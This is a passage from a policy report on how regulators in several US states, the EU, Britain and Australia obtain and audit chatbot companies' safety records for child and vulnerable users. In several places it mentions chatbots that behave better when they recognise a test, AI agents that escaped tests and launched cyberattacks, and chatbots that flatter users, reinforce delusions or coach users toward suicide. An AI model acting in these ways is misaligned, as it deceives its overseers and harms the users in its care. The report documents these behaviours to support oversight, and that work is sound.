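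Critics of New York's law object more to how much it prohibits. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, who says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that asks a crying child "Are you safe?" might be asking an unsolicited question about her emotions.

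Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to opponents that lawmakers had to prevent more deaths like Adam Raine's. That is a strong argument for having a law, but it doesn't address the complaint about vague definitions. The Attorney General could address it through regulations, although the law takes effect only two months after Hochul signed it.

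The cost of complying is difficult to judge because companies must follow different rules in different states. Eichen and Leong note that largely the same age estimation methods will probably satisfy California and Colorado, which should save some work. Adam's Law also limits costs by exempting smaller operators from audits and letting companies reuse assessments and audits. OpenAI supported the law, and Lecher quotes the company as saying that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". This suggests that a large company can afford to comply, but it is weak evidence that a companion app company with 20 employees can.

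### Did legislators weaken Adam's Law?

Some child advocates thought the bill was too weak even before legislators removed several of its strongest provisions. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed a spring 2026 draft because the draft did not ban emotional manipulation outright and covered only severe emotional harm. The institute also wanted the bill to address "AI cheating", which it called the greatest threat to risk assessment. The final law restricts flattery, emotional reliance and other manipulative behaviour, but it does not require companies to check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

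| | Spring 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit | Every year, under standards set by the Attorney General | Every two years, and before a modification that the operator finds riskier for children |
| Full audit report | Sent to the Attorney General | Available to the Attorney General for cause |
| Public information | Annual report by the Attorney General; anonymised audit data for researchers | High-level summary by the operator |
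| Children's conversations | Deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise | No general deletion rule; some self-harm records kept for three years |
| Families' lawsuits | Could seek punitive damages | Actual damages and other relief; punitive damages not listed |

A later draft would also have required operators to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to minors. Legislators removed this general duty before the final vote.

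The sponsors defended the law as a compromise. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said they had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". Adam Raine's parents called the law a serious and much-needed step forward. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

The sponsors also had reason to fear a veto. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He argued that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots at all.

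Not every change made the law weaker. A company that releases four models a year will have to write more assessments than it would have under an annual rule, unless it treats the models as comparable. Dropping the 48-hour deletion rule also preserves conversations that an investigator may need. But the case for no longer sending every audit report to the Attorney General seems weak. The earlier drafts already kept most of each report confidential, so companies could have protected their trade secrets without the state having to show cause to get a report.

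## What do the European Union, Britain and Australia require?

Regulators in the European Union, Britain and Australia can routinely demand a company's safety records, whereas California's Attorney General needs cause to see a full audit report. But the European, British and Australian laws leave out many chatbots, often for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the chatbots are.

| | EU: Digital Services Act | Britain: Online Safety Act | Britain: data protection law | Australia: industry codes and legal notices |
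|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | ChatGPT, and chatbots built into the largest platforms | Those that search the web or let users share content | Any whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | General and companion chatbots |
| What companies assess | Risks to society, including harm to minors and to mental wellbeing | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | The risk of children meeting age-restricted material |
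| When | Every year, and before critical changes | Before significant changes, with regular reviews | Before using the data | As the codes require |
| Who sees the records | The European Commission; the public gets an edited version | Ofcom, on request | The Information Commissioner, on request | The eSafety Commissioner, who publishes a summary of companies' answers |

### When will ChatGPT's European risk assessment appear?

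The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot classified this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026), and has until about the end of the year to comply. A companion app with two million European users would be far below the threshold.

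Article 34 of the DSA requires a designated company to assess "systemic risks" every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, a requirement that California's legislators dropped from Adam's Law. The risks include illegal content, harm to minors and serious harm to anyone's physical or mental wellbeing. OpenAI should therefore have to consider adults in a manic episode as well as suicidal teenagers.

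Under Article 37, the company must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can inspect data and premises and question the company, whereas Adam's Law mentions only documents. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or justify rejecting them. The company sends both the assessment and the audit to the Commission and publishes them without the confidential parts.

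The public may have to wait until about March 2028 to read ChatGPT's first risk assessment and audit, if OpenAI follows the same timetable as the first platforms the Commission designated. The Commission designated those platforms in April 2023, and they published their first assessments and audits 19 months later.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that many questions about the designation will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise OpenAI. Because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, the Commission should check that OpenAI's risk assessment also covers conversations in which the chatbot doesn't search the web, such as one where a teenager describes her self-harm.

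### What have audits under the DSA concluded about minors?

Other companies' reports give some idea of what to expect. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protections for children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment: the use of its app by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Google added AI-related suicide and self-harm, and users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

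The clearest adverse conclusion was about the pornography site Pornhub, which again refused to check the age of all its visitors. It argued that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can reject a paying client's reasoning, but the first bad rating evidently did not persuade Pornhub to change its policy, and only the Commission can compel it to.

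Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether a service is safe. Companies had also not yet published all of the 2026 reports.

### The missing assessment of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

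The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the questions under consideration. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Another is whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before it introduced Grok's features. The second should be much easier to answer, because it depends on whether X has a report that predates the launch.

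Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of the three annual reports it had produced. In one, the company described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk. She argues that X had to include Grok in its assessments because Grok is either part of X or a system related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a company could avoid assessing a dangerous chatbot by treating it as a separate service.

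In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. But according to Scott and Jahangir, the assessment was mostly about images that people make elsewhere and then post on X. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December.

The Commission went further with TikTok, concluding in preliminary findings in November 2026 that the company had not adequately assessed how its video feed could draw users into a "rabbit hole" of similar videos. These included videos about sadness, isolation and body image, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). Watching 50 such videos in a row may be harmful even if each one is harmless on its own. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot whose replies are each acceptable but together reinforce a delusion over a long conversation.

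### How much does the AI Act add?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A companion app might break this rule if it pressed children to spend money by threatening to leave them. It is less clear that the ban would protect a recently bereaved adult, because grief is neither a disability nor obviously a "social situation".

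The Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to consider whether these could harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups. This duty comes closest to the risk assessment that a companion app needs, but it rarely applies to companion apps. Fraser and colleagues note that the Act treated companion chatbots as low-risk, with only basic transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

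Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. For the most capable models, it concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Developers must also consider other serious risks, including those to public health, but the code was not designed around harm to individual users, such as someone who is suicidal.

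The 2026 amendments also banned AI tools for making fake nude images, effective at the start of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions like this one more than it needs to enforce its existing rules. The Grok case supports her, since the DSA already required X to assess such risks.

### Which chatbots does Britain's Online Safety Act cover?

Eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom is the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, mainly with social media and search engines in mind. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

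- users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
- it does not search more than one website or database when it replies;
- it cannot generate pornographic images, video or audio.

A companion app that sends only text could meet all three, even if it engaged in explicit role-play with a 14-year-old. A chatbot that meets only the first two must keep children away from its pornography, but has no duty to assess other risks.

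Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the duties on illegal content and child safety do not apply to a private reply that involves no web search and that users cannot share with each other, according to Ofcom (2026). If a teenager asks ChatGPT about suicide methods, her legal protection may depend on whether the chatbot searched the web for its answer.

For the same reason, Ofcom could investigate the sexual images that Grok produced on X but not those from the stand-alone Grok app. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap, and on 8 December the government began consulting on how to use it. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation will close on 26 January 2027 and regulations will follow that year. But the proposals concern illegal content, such as content that encourages suicide. Advice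 to a 13-year-old on how to live on 500 calories a day is usually legal, so it might remain outside the rules.

### What does Ofcom accept as good evidence?

Since July 2025, a service that children are likely to use must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" children's risk assessment. Ofcom's guidance recommends considering five age groups separately, from children aged five and under to 16- and 17-year-olds. Under the guidance, every service should use core evidence, such as complaints, data on users' ages, past incidents and the performance of existing safeguards. Large or riskier services should add enhanced evidence, such as product tests, independent experts' views, research with users and outside audits.

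Many companies' first risk assessments were poor. Ofcom (2026) reviewed more than 100 assessments, totalling over 10,000 pages, and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revised versions or more information. *New Year, New Risk Assessment*, a summary of Ofcom's conclusions by the law firm Katten, reports that 69 of 104 assessments did not name a person responsible. Many also lacked a plan for assessing new features, a serious omission for chatbots because companies update them so often.

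In its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, accused platforms of systematically downplaying the risk of suicide and self-harm. It also complained that the regulator, Ofcom, had seen clear breaches without taking enforcement action. Ofcom was later stricter with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Ofcom's *Snap Inc's compliance assurances* (2026) records that Snap's first revision of its illegal content assessment did not resolve the regulator's concerns. Snap then improved the assessment materially under pressure from Ofcom's enforcement team.

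Ofcom has also persuaded some companies to do more than the law requires. Ofcom (2026) announced in May that five large services had agreed to notify it whenever they updated a risk assessment before a significant change. This could let Ofcom examine a new chatbot feature before children use it. However, the agreement covers social media, video and gaming platforms, not stand-alone chatbots.

Ofcom's chatbot cases have so far revealed little about what a good children's risk assessment looks like. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, partly to examine X's children's risk assessment. It used legal powers to demand information and planned to test Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that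 in October the regulator set aside the questions about children to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography, and X had fixed the fault. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had assessed the risks to children properly.

A second case concerns Novi, whose companion chatbot service, Joi.com, had between 100,000 and 300,000 British users in late 2025. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* explains that Ofcom is investigating the company's age checks, not its risk assessment.

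### The five versions of Snap's My AI assessment

The most detailed public example of a regulator examining a chatbot's risk assessment comes from data protection law. Under the UK GDPR, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. This requirement applies whether or not a chatbot searches the web, so it covers many products that the Online Safety Act does not cover. The company must consider any harm that its use of the data could cause, including harm unrelated to privacy.

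Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat subscribers on 27 February 2023 and extended it to all British users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows that about 35% of the chatbot's daily British users between those dates were aged 13 to 17.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, met Snap the day after the wider launch. It later asked informally for the impact assessment, but Snap replied that this was a "live document" and that it was not inclined to share it yet. On 19 May the ICO issued a legal notice demanding every version. Snap supplied the latest one a week later, followed by three earlier versions with some parts blacked out. It provided complete copies on 5 June, after the ICO insisted. The ICO then issued a second notice demanding the internal documents that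 the assessments referred to.

| Version | Date | What was happening | Residual risk for ages 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 February 2023 | Three days before the launch for subscribers | High |
| Second | 13 April 2023 | Six days before the launch for everyone | High |
| Third | 19 May 2023 | The ICO issued its first notice that day | High |
| Fourth | 26 May 2023 | Snap gave this version to the ICO that day | High |
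| Fifth | 22 November 2023 | Almost seven weeks after the ICO's provisional findings | No risk rated high |

In the first four versions, Snap rated harm to teenagers as "probable" and "significant", marked the residual risk as "high", and recorded it as "accepted". The law requires a company to consult the ICO before going ahead if a high risk remains after safeguards, and Snap had not done so.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law, and proposed to stop it using British users' data for My AI until it had completed a proper assessment. Early versions of Snap's assessment gave single-word ratings with no reasons. Snap stated in the first two that the risks were worse for teenagers, but listed no extra measures to protect them. It also relied on an in-app warning not to share sensitive information, but had removed that warning from the notice users saw.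 An inspector could have found this just by opening the app.

Snap said the "high" rating was a mistake. In a signed statement, a senior executive said that staff had agreed on "medium" at meetings in the three days before the first version, then recorded the rating wrongly and copied the error into the next three versions. The ICO found some inconsistency between this account and Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation.

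That may be what happened, but minutes written at the time would be stronger evidence than a statement written after the regulator objected. The choice of word mattered because "high" required Snap to consult the ICO and "medium" did not. Adam's Law creates a similar incentive to choose the lower rating, because it requires extra audits for riskier modifications.

The fifth version was much better. Snap described step by step what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, and how long each company kept it. Snap identified seven main risks, including teenagers' excessive reliance on My AI for emotional support. For each, it gave the likelihood, severity, safeguards and residual risk, and named the other safeguards it had considered and rejected. It also worked through the 15 principles of the ICO's design code for children. Its measures for teenagers included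 using the lower of a user's stated and estimated age, and letting parents see whether their child was using the chatbot.

In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version of the assessment complied with the law and closed the case without a penalty. It made no final ruling that the earlier versions had been unlawful. My AI had been available to children for almost nine months before Snap completed an assessment that satisfied the regulator.

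The ICO based its decision on the depth of Snap's analysis and expressly declined to endorse several of the company's conclusions. For example, Snap predicted that people would be "more tentative" about sharing personal information with My AI than with a search engine, but in the same document it listed oversharing by teenagers as a risk. The ICO did not have to decide which was more likely, and its decision did not depend on any test of how My AI answered distressed teenagers. A company can therefore pass this kind of review with a thorough, well-argued assessment that turns out to be wrong.

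Data protection law also lets British regulators investigate cases that the Online Safety Act does not cover. In February 2026, when Ofcom could not investigate illegal images from the stand-alone Grok app, the ICO opened an investigation into X and xAI, the company that develops Grok.

### Australia's questions to four companion apps

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It asked how they protected children from sexual content, how they responded to self-harm, and how they prevented users from generating child sexual abuse material. eSafety published a summary of the answers in March 2026. The answers included many facts that the companies had not volunteered.

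All four relied mainly on users' own statements of their age or app store ratings. The other main findings are below. A dash means eSafety's summary reported no failing by that company.

| | Character.AI | Nomi | Chai | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to crisis support when self-harm was detected | – | No | No | No |
| Checks for harmful material | – | Not on all models | Outputs not checked on all models | Not on all models |
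| Dedicated safety staff or moderators | – | None | – | None |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) | – | Not on all models | – | Not on all models |
| What changed after the notices | Age checks; no chat for under-18s | Promised further age checks | Chat only for paying subscribers | Withdrew from Australia |

The questions worked because they were specific. A company can easily write that it takes safety seriously, but it would find it much harder to give a vague answer about how many moderators it employs or whether it tests every model. A regulator could send the same questions to 50 companies at little cost, and a small company could answer them without commissioning an audit.

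Some of the changes were less impressive than they seem. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, while it was facing lawsuits in America, so the notice may not have been the main reason for its change. Chai's subscription may deter some children, but paying doesn't prove a user's age. Chub AI's withdrawal did not protect children in other countries.

The bigger weakness is that the companies described their own safeguards. eSafety faulted all of the four companies but Character.AI on crisis referrals. But when Liao and colleagues tested three Character.AI characters a few months later, each averaged at least 15 unsafe behaviours per conversation with simulated suicidal users. These tests show why a regulator should follow up a notice by testing the product, although they were not designed to check Character.AI's answers to eSafety.

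Australia also has industry codes, which trade bodies draft and eSafety can enforce. Since March 2026, codes on age-restricted material have required companion chatbots either to prevent sexually explicit content or to check users' ages. The chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The codes could affect many families. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. The 8% who had used a companion suggest a national total of about 200,000 children. Fraser and colleagues judge the Australian code very strong on accountability but say it needs more measures against harmful relationships. A code built around restricted material could easily miss a chatbot telling a lonely 12-year-old that it will be heartbroken when she logs off,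 because the message isn't sexual, violent or illegal. New York's law would probably forbid it.

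## How can regulators obtain the records, and who can audit them?

American authorities can get a chatbot company's safety records by ordering it to answer questions, demanding documents in an investigation, or suing. None of these requires an audit law, but the process is slow and most of the records stay secret. Regular audits could help, although few of the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies specialise in harm to vulnerable users.

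### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025, the FTC sent seven companies orders containing the most thorough official questions so far about chatbots and children. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. *AI companion bots* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce such an order and a company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it.

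Under the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), each company had 45 days to file a report, sworn by an official who had prepared or supervised it. Most questions covered the period since January 2022. The FTC defined "documents" to include drafts, staff chat messages and work files on employees' own devices. It asked each company for:

- the harms it had looked for before releasing each version of its chatbot, with the metrics and thresholds it used;
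- every safeguard it had considered or tested, and why it rejected any of them;
- the job title and expertise of the person who approved the release;
- its methods of finding harm after release, such as classifiers, human review and complaints;
- all documents about concerns that employees or contractors had raised, including what the company did in response.

Companies leave most of these records out of their published policies. One reason for the last question may be press reports that staff had warned their employers about chatbots and young users. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, cited those reports as a reason for her concern.

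The FTC also asked how many minutes a day people in each age group spent with the chatbot, at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles. The 95th percentile could reveal dependence that an average would hide. OpenAI says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. If 94% of them spent four minutes and 6% spent three hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes, but the 95th percentile would be three hours.

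The FTC's questions are weaker on vulnerable adults. Its definition of a "negative impact" covers any adverse effect on anyone, so a company should include psychosis in a 40-year-old. But the questions put all users above 25 in one age group. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand wrote to the FTC about older people. Their *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot that had assured him it was a real person. A company could fully answer the FTC's questions about age without showing how many users like him it had.

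The FTC's list of recipients includes Character.AI's maker and the largest general chatbot companies, but omits Anthropic and the makers of Replika, Chai and Nomi.

### What has come of the orders?

The FTC began to receive answers in November 2025 (Hughes, 2025, *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*). In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year" (2027). The FTC had published no findings by early December 2026.

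That would be quick, since Ferguson said studies of this kind usually take about five years. He chose only a few companies so that the study would finish before the industry changed. It may have changed anyway, as OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model several times since the orders went out. Some of the tests in the report will therefore concern models that nobody uses. Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked the providers of four companion apps much narrower questions and published a summary of their answers in five months.

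The report may also leave out which company did what, because the FTC told the companies that it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. A parent might learn that three of the seven companies had released a chatbot without testing it for self-harm, but not whether her son uses one of those chatbots.

### Investigations and subpoenas

If the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents or answer questions for a law enforcement investigation. DLA Piper says the FTC does not use the answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, though the study can influence which cases the agency brings later. If the answers showed that a company had misled parents, the FTC would probably have to open an investigation and demand the evidence again.

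Ferguson told MLex in June that he wanted to understand chatbots before taking enforcement action. But that summer the FTC opened an investigation into the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies pose to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The investigation followed cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped from tests, so it may not deal much with distressed users.

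State officials can issue similar demands. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*, a briefing from another law firm, Kelley Drye, advises chatbot companies to prepare for subpoenas and civil investigative demands from state and federal regulators.

### The attorneys general's letter and the states' lawsuits

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce delusions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the recipients, including Anthropic and the smaller companion apps that the FTC had left out. The attorneys general asked for meetings and for commitments by 16 January 2026. Some of their offices later sued OpenAI, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

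The letter covers more kinds of vulnerable user than most chatbot laws do. The copy on the Iowa Attorney General's website lists children, the elderly and people with mental illness, and mentions harm to people with no earlier vulnerability. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), the attorneys general asked for safety tests, staff training, named executives responsible for the problem, independent audits, and recall procedures with a record of success. A recall would presumably mean withdrawing a harmful model, as OpenAI did with its over-agreeable version of GPT-4o.

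But a company can ignore a letter or reply with its published policies. The letter's main legal value may be as proof that the company was warned.

Ten months later, on 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Five of them had signed the letter: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia. According to Levy, Iowa alleges that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people towards suicide. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

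Lawsuits can uncover more than the other routes because each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. But they are slow, and the internal messages about Meta's companion chatbots became public 25 months after New Mexico sued. A settlement can also end a case before the evidence comes out. Levy notes that Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media.

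*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of about 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI alone. With so many cases, at least some records will probably emerge.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study | 45 days to answer; report expected in 2027 | Seven companies, including drafts and staff concerns | Confidential answers published only in aggregate or anonymous form |
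| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | Deadline set in each case | Companies under investigation | Usually secret unless the agency brings a case |
| Attorneys general's letter | Five weeks to respond | 13 companies, but only what they volunteer | Public letter; replies can stay private |
| State lawsuit | About two years in New Mexico | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | Public if used in open court, unless a judge seals them |

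### What can each level of access verify?

A legal right to records leaves open which ones an auditor should see. Suppose a company claims to protect teenagers who tell its chatbot about self-harm. An auditor could check different parts of this claim with different kinds of access.

| Access | What an auditor can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether a helpline appears, and whether notifications are off on a new teenager's account | How often this works for real users |
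| Research interface | How often a model gives unsafe replies to thousands of scripted messages | Whether age checks, memory and parental alerts work |
| Internal test results | Whether the company tested for self-harm before release, and what it found | Whether the test resembled real conversations |
| Logs and staff interviews | Whether a real disclosure led to a review or an alert, and who knew of failures | What happened in crises that no system detected |
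| Configuration and model internals | Which threshold, instructions and training signals the company used | Whether those choices were good for users |

An auditor who tests the public product needs no cooperation from the company and sees what a child sees. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that parental alerts were missing this way. A research interface, which lets a program send messages directly to the model, is better for measuring failure rates because the auditor can repeat each conversation many times.

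The company supplies the evidence at the other three levels, so an auditor has to check that it is complete. One way is to combine levels, for example by posing as a 15-year-old on a test account, disclosing self-harm at 9.04 on a Tuesday evening, and later asking to see the log entry. If there is no entry, the log is incomplete. If the entry shows a score of 0.93 and no action, the auditor can ask the reviewers why. The company must not know in advance which accounts belong to the auditor.

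Staff interviews are most useful when documents are ambiguous. For example, when Snap blamed a recording error for the "high" risk rating in its My AI assessments, an auditor could have interviewed the people at the meetings separately, before they could compare recollections.

Part of the configuration is easy to understand, although it sounds like the most technical level. The threshold for alerting a parent may be a single number in a settings file, and the instructions for a companion character may be a page of ordinary English. If the company tells its "best friend" character to make users feel guilty for leaving, an auditor can identify the problem by reading the instructions, without running test conversations.

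The model's internals are harder to interpret. An auditor might examine the reward signals used in training, such as the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o too agreeable. Researchers can also study the activity inside a model for signs that it recognises it is being tested. These methods are still imperfect, and a leak of the model could be very damaging, so companies have good reason to restrict this level of access.

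An auditor rarely needs all of a company's records. An account and a set of prompts may be enough to check a ban on romantic role-play with children, but checking a claim about how many children in crisis get help requires the logs. Auditors in California may not always see those logs, because Adam's Law guarantees them access only to documents.

### How can an auditor examine private conversations?

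Conversation logs are the best evidence of harm in real use, but they contain things people would not tell their families. The FTC asked for users' complaints with identifying details removed. It told companies to contact its staff before sending sensitive health information, and not to hand over the content of users' communications where federal privacy law forbids it. A regulator may therefore need a way to learn from conversations without collecting them.

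Redaction, or removing identifying details, is the most familiar way to protect users' privacy. Software can delete names, addresses and phone numbers, but a person may still be identifiable from an unusual illness or a description of a family quarrel. Removing more detail can destroy evidence the auditor needs. If a 16-year-old writes "i won't be around for my birthday" and the software deletes "birthday" as personal information, an auditor might mistake a possible suicide warning for a holiday plan. The company could also delete something embarrassing and claim it was private. To check for both problems, the auditor should compare a few redacted conversations with the originals.

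Sampling on site avoids some of these problems. The auditor chooses conversations at random and reads them on the company's computers, without taking copies away. If 1% of conversations with flagged teenagers contained a dangerous reply, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. An auditor who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But at a company that flags two million conversations a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 20,000 conversations with dangerous replies each week.

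The auditor, not the company, has to draw the sample of conversations, and the sample should include some that no classifier flagged. Some users will object to a stranger reading their chats for an audit they never agreed to. A company can reduce this intrusion, but not eliminate it, by limiting the number of readers and having each sign a confidentiality agreement.

In an aggregate query, the auditor writes a question, the company runs it on its full logs, and the auditor receives only a count, so nobody has to read a conversation. An auditor could ask, for example, how many users under 18 had at least ten self-harm flags above 90% confidence in a month, and how many of those users' accounts a person reviewed. If the second number were much lower than the first, the company would have left many flagged accounts without human review, which is the kind of failure that Adam Raine's parents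 allege.

Even counts can reveal private information about individual users. Suppose one query shows that 12 users in a small town have self-harm flags, and a second query, which excludes people who joined last week, shows 11. If only one person joined last week, the auditor knows that this person was flagged. To prevent this, the company can refuse to release small counts or add a small random error to each count. Such errors barely affect a count of 50,000 but can make a count of 12 useless, so an auditor would still need on-site sampling to study rare harms.

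The methods work best together. An auditor could use aggregate queries to find out where safeguards seem to fail, read a small sample of the relevant conversations on site, and publish only redacted examples.

### Who will do the audits?

AB 1405, the California law that establishes the register of AI auditors, regulates the auditors but doesn't specify what they must examine. It therefore helps vulnerable users only when another law requires an audit of risks to them, as Adam's Law does for children.

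Illinois also enacted an AI audit law in July 2026, and California followed in September with a law on independent verification bodies for AI. How much any such law helps suicidal users depends largely on how it defines harm. An auditor assigned to look for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, could give a company an excellent report without reading a single conversation about self-harm.

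The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as part of an accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must choose their auditors. The deadlines don't establish whether the auditors will examine harm to vulnerable users. None of the six companies specialises in companion apps, which did worst in Liao and colleagues' tests.

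Some evaluators already work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

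This is much deeper access than most outside testers have had, but most of these organisations focus on problems other than risks to vulnerable users. METR is best known for measuring how well AI systems can act on their own, Apollo Research for studying deception by models, and Goodfire for examining models' internals. Transluce, however, has tested how chatbots respond to simulated users with delusions or suicidal thoughts, and it could do similar work with OpenAI's internal records if the agreed scope allows it.

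Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two have similar levels of access, but their authority comes from different sources. The government appoints bank examiners and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators in.

### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

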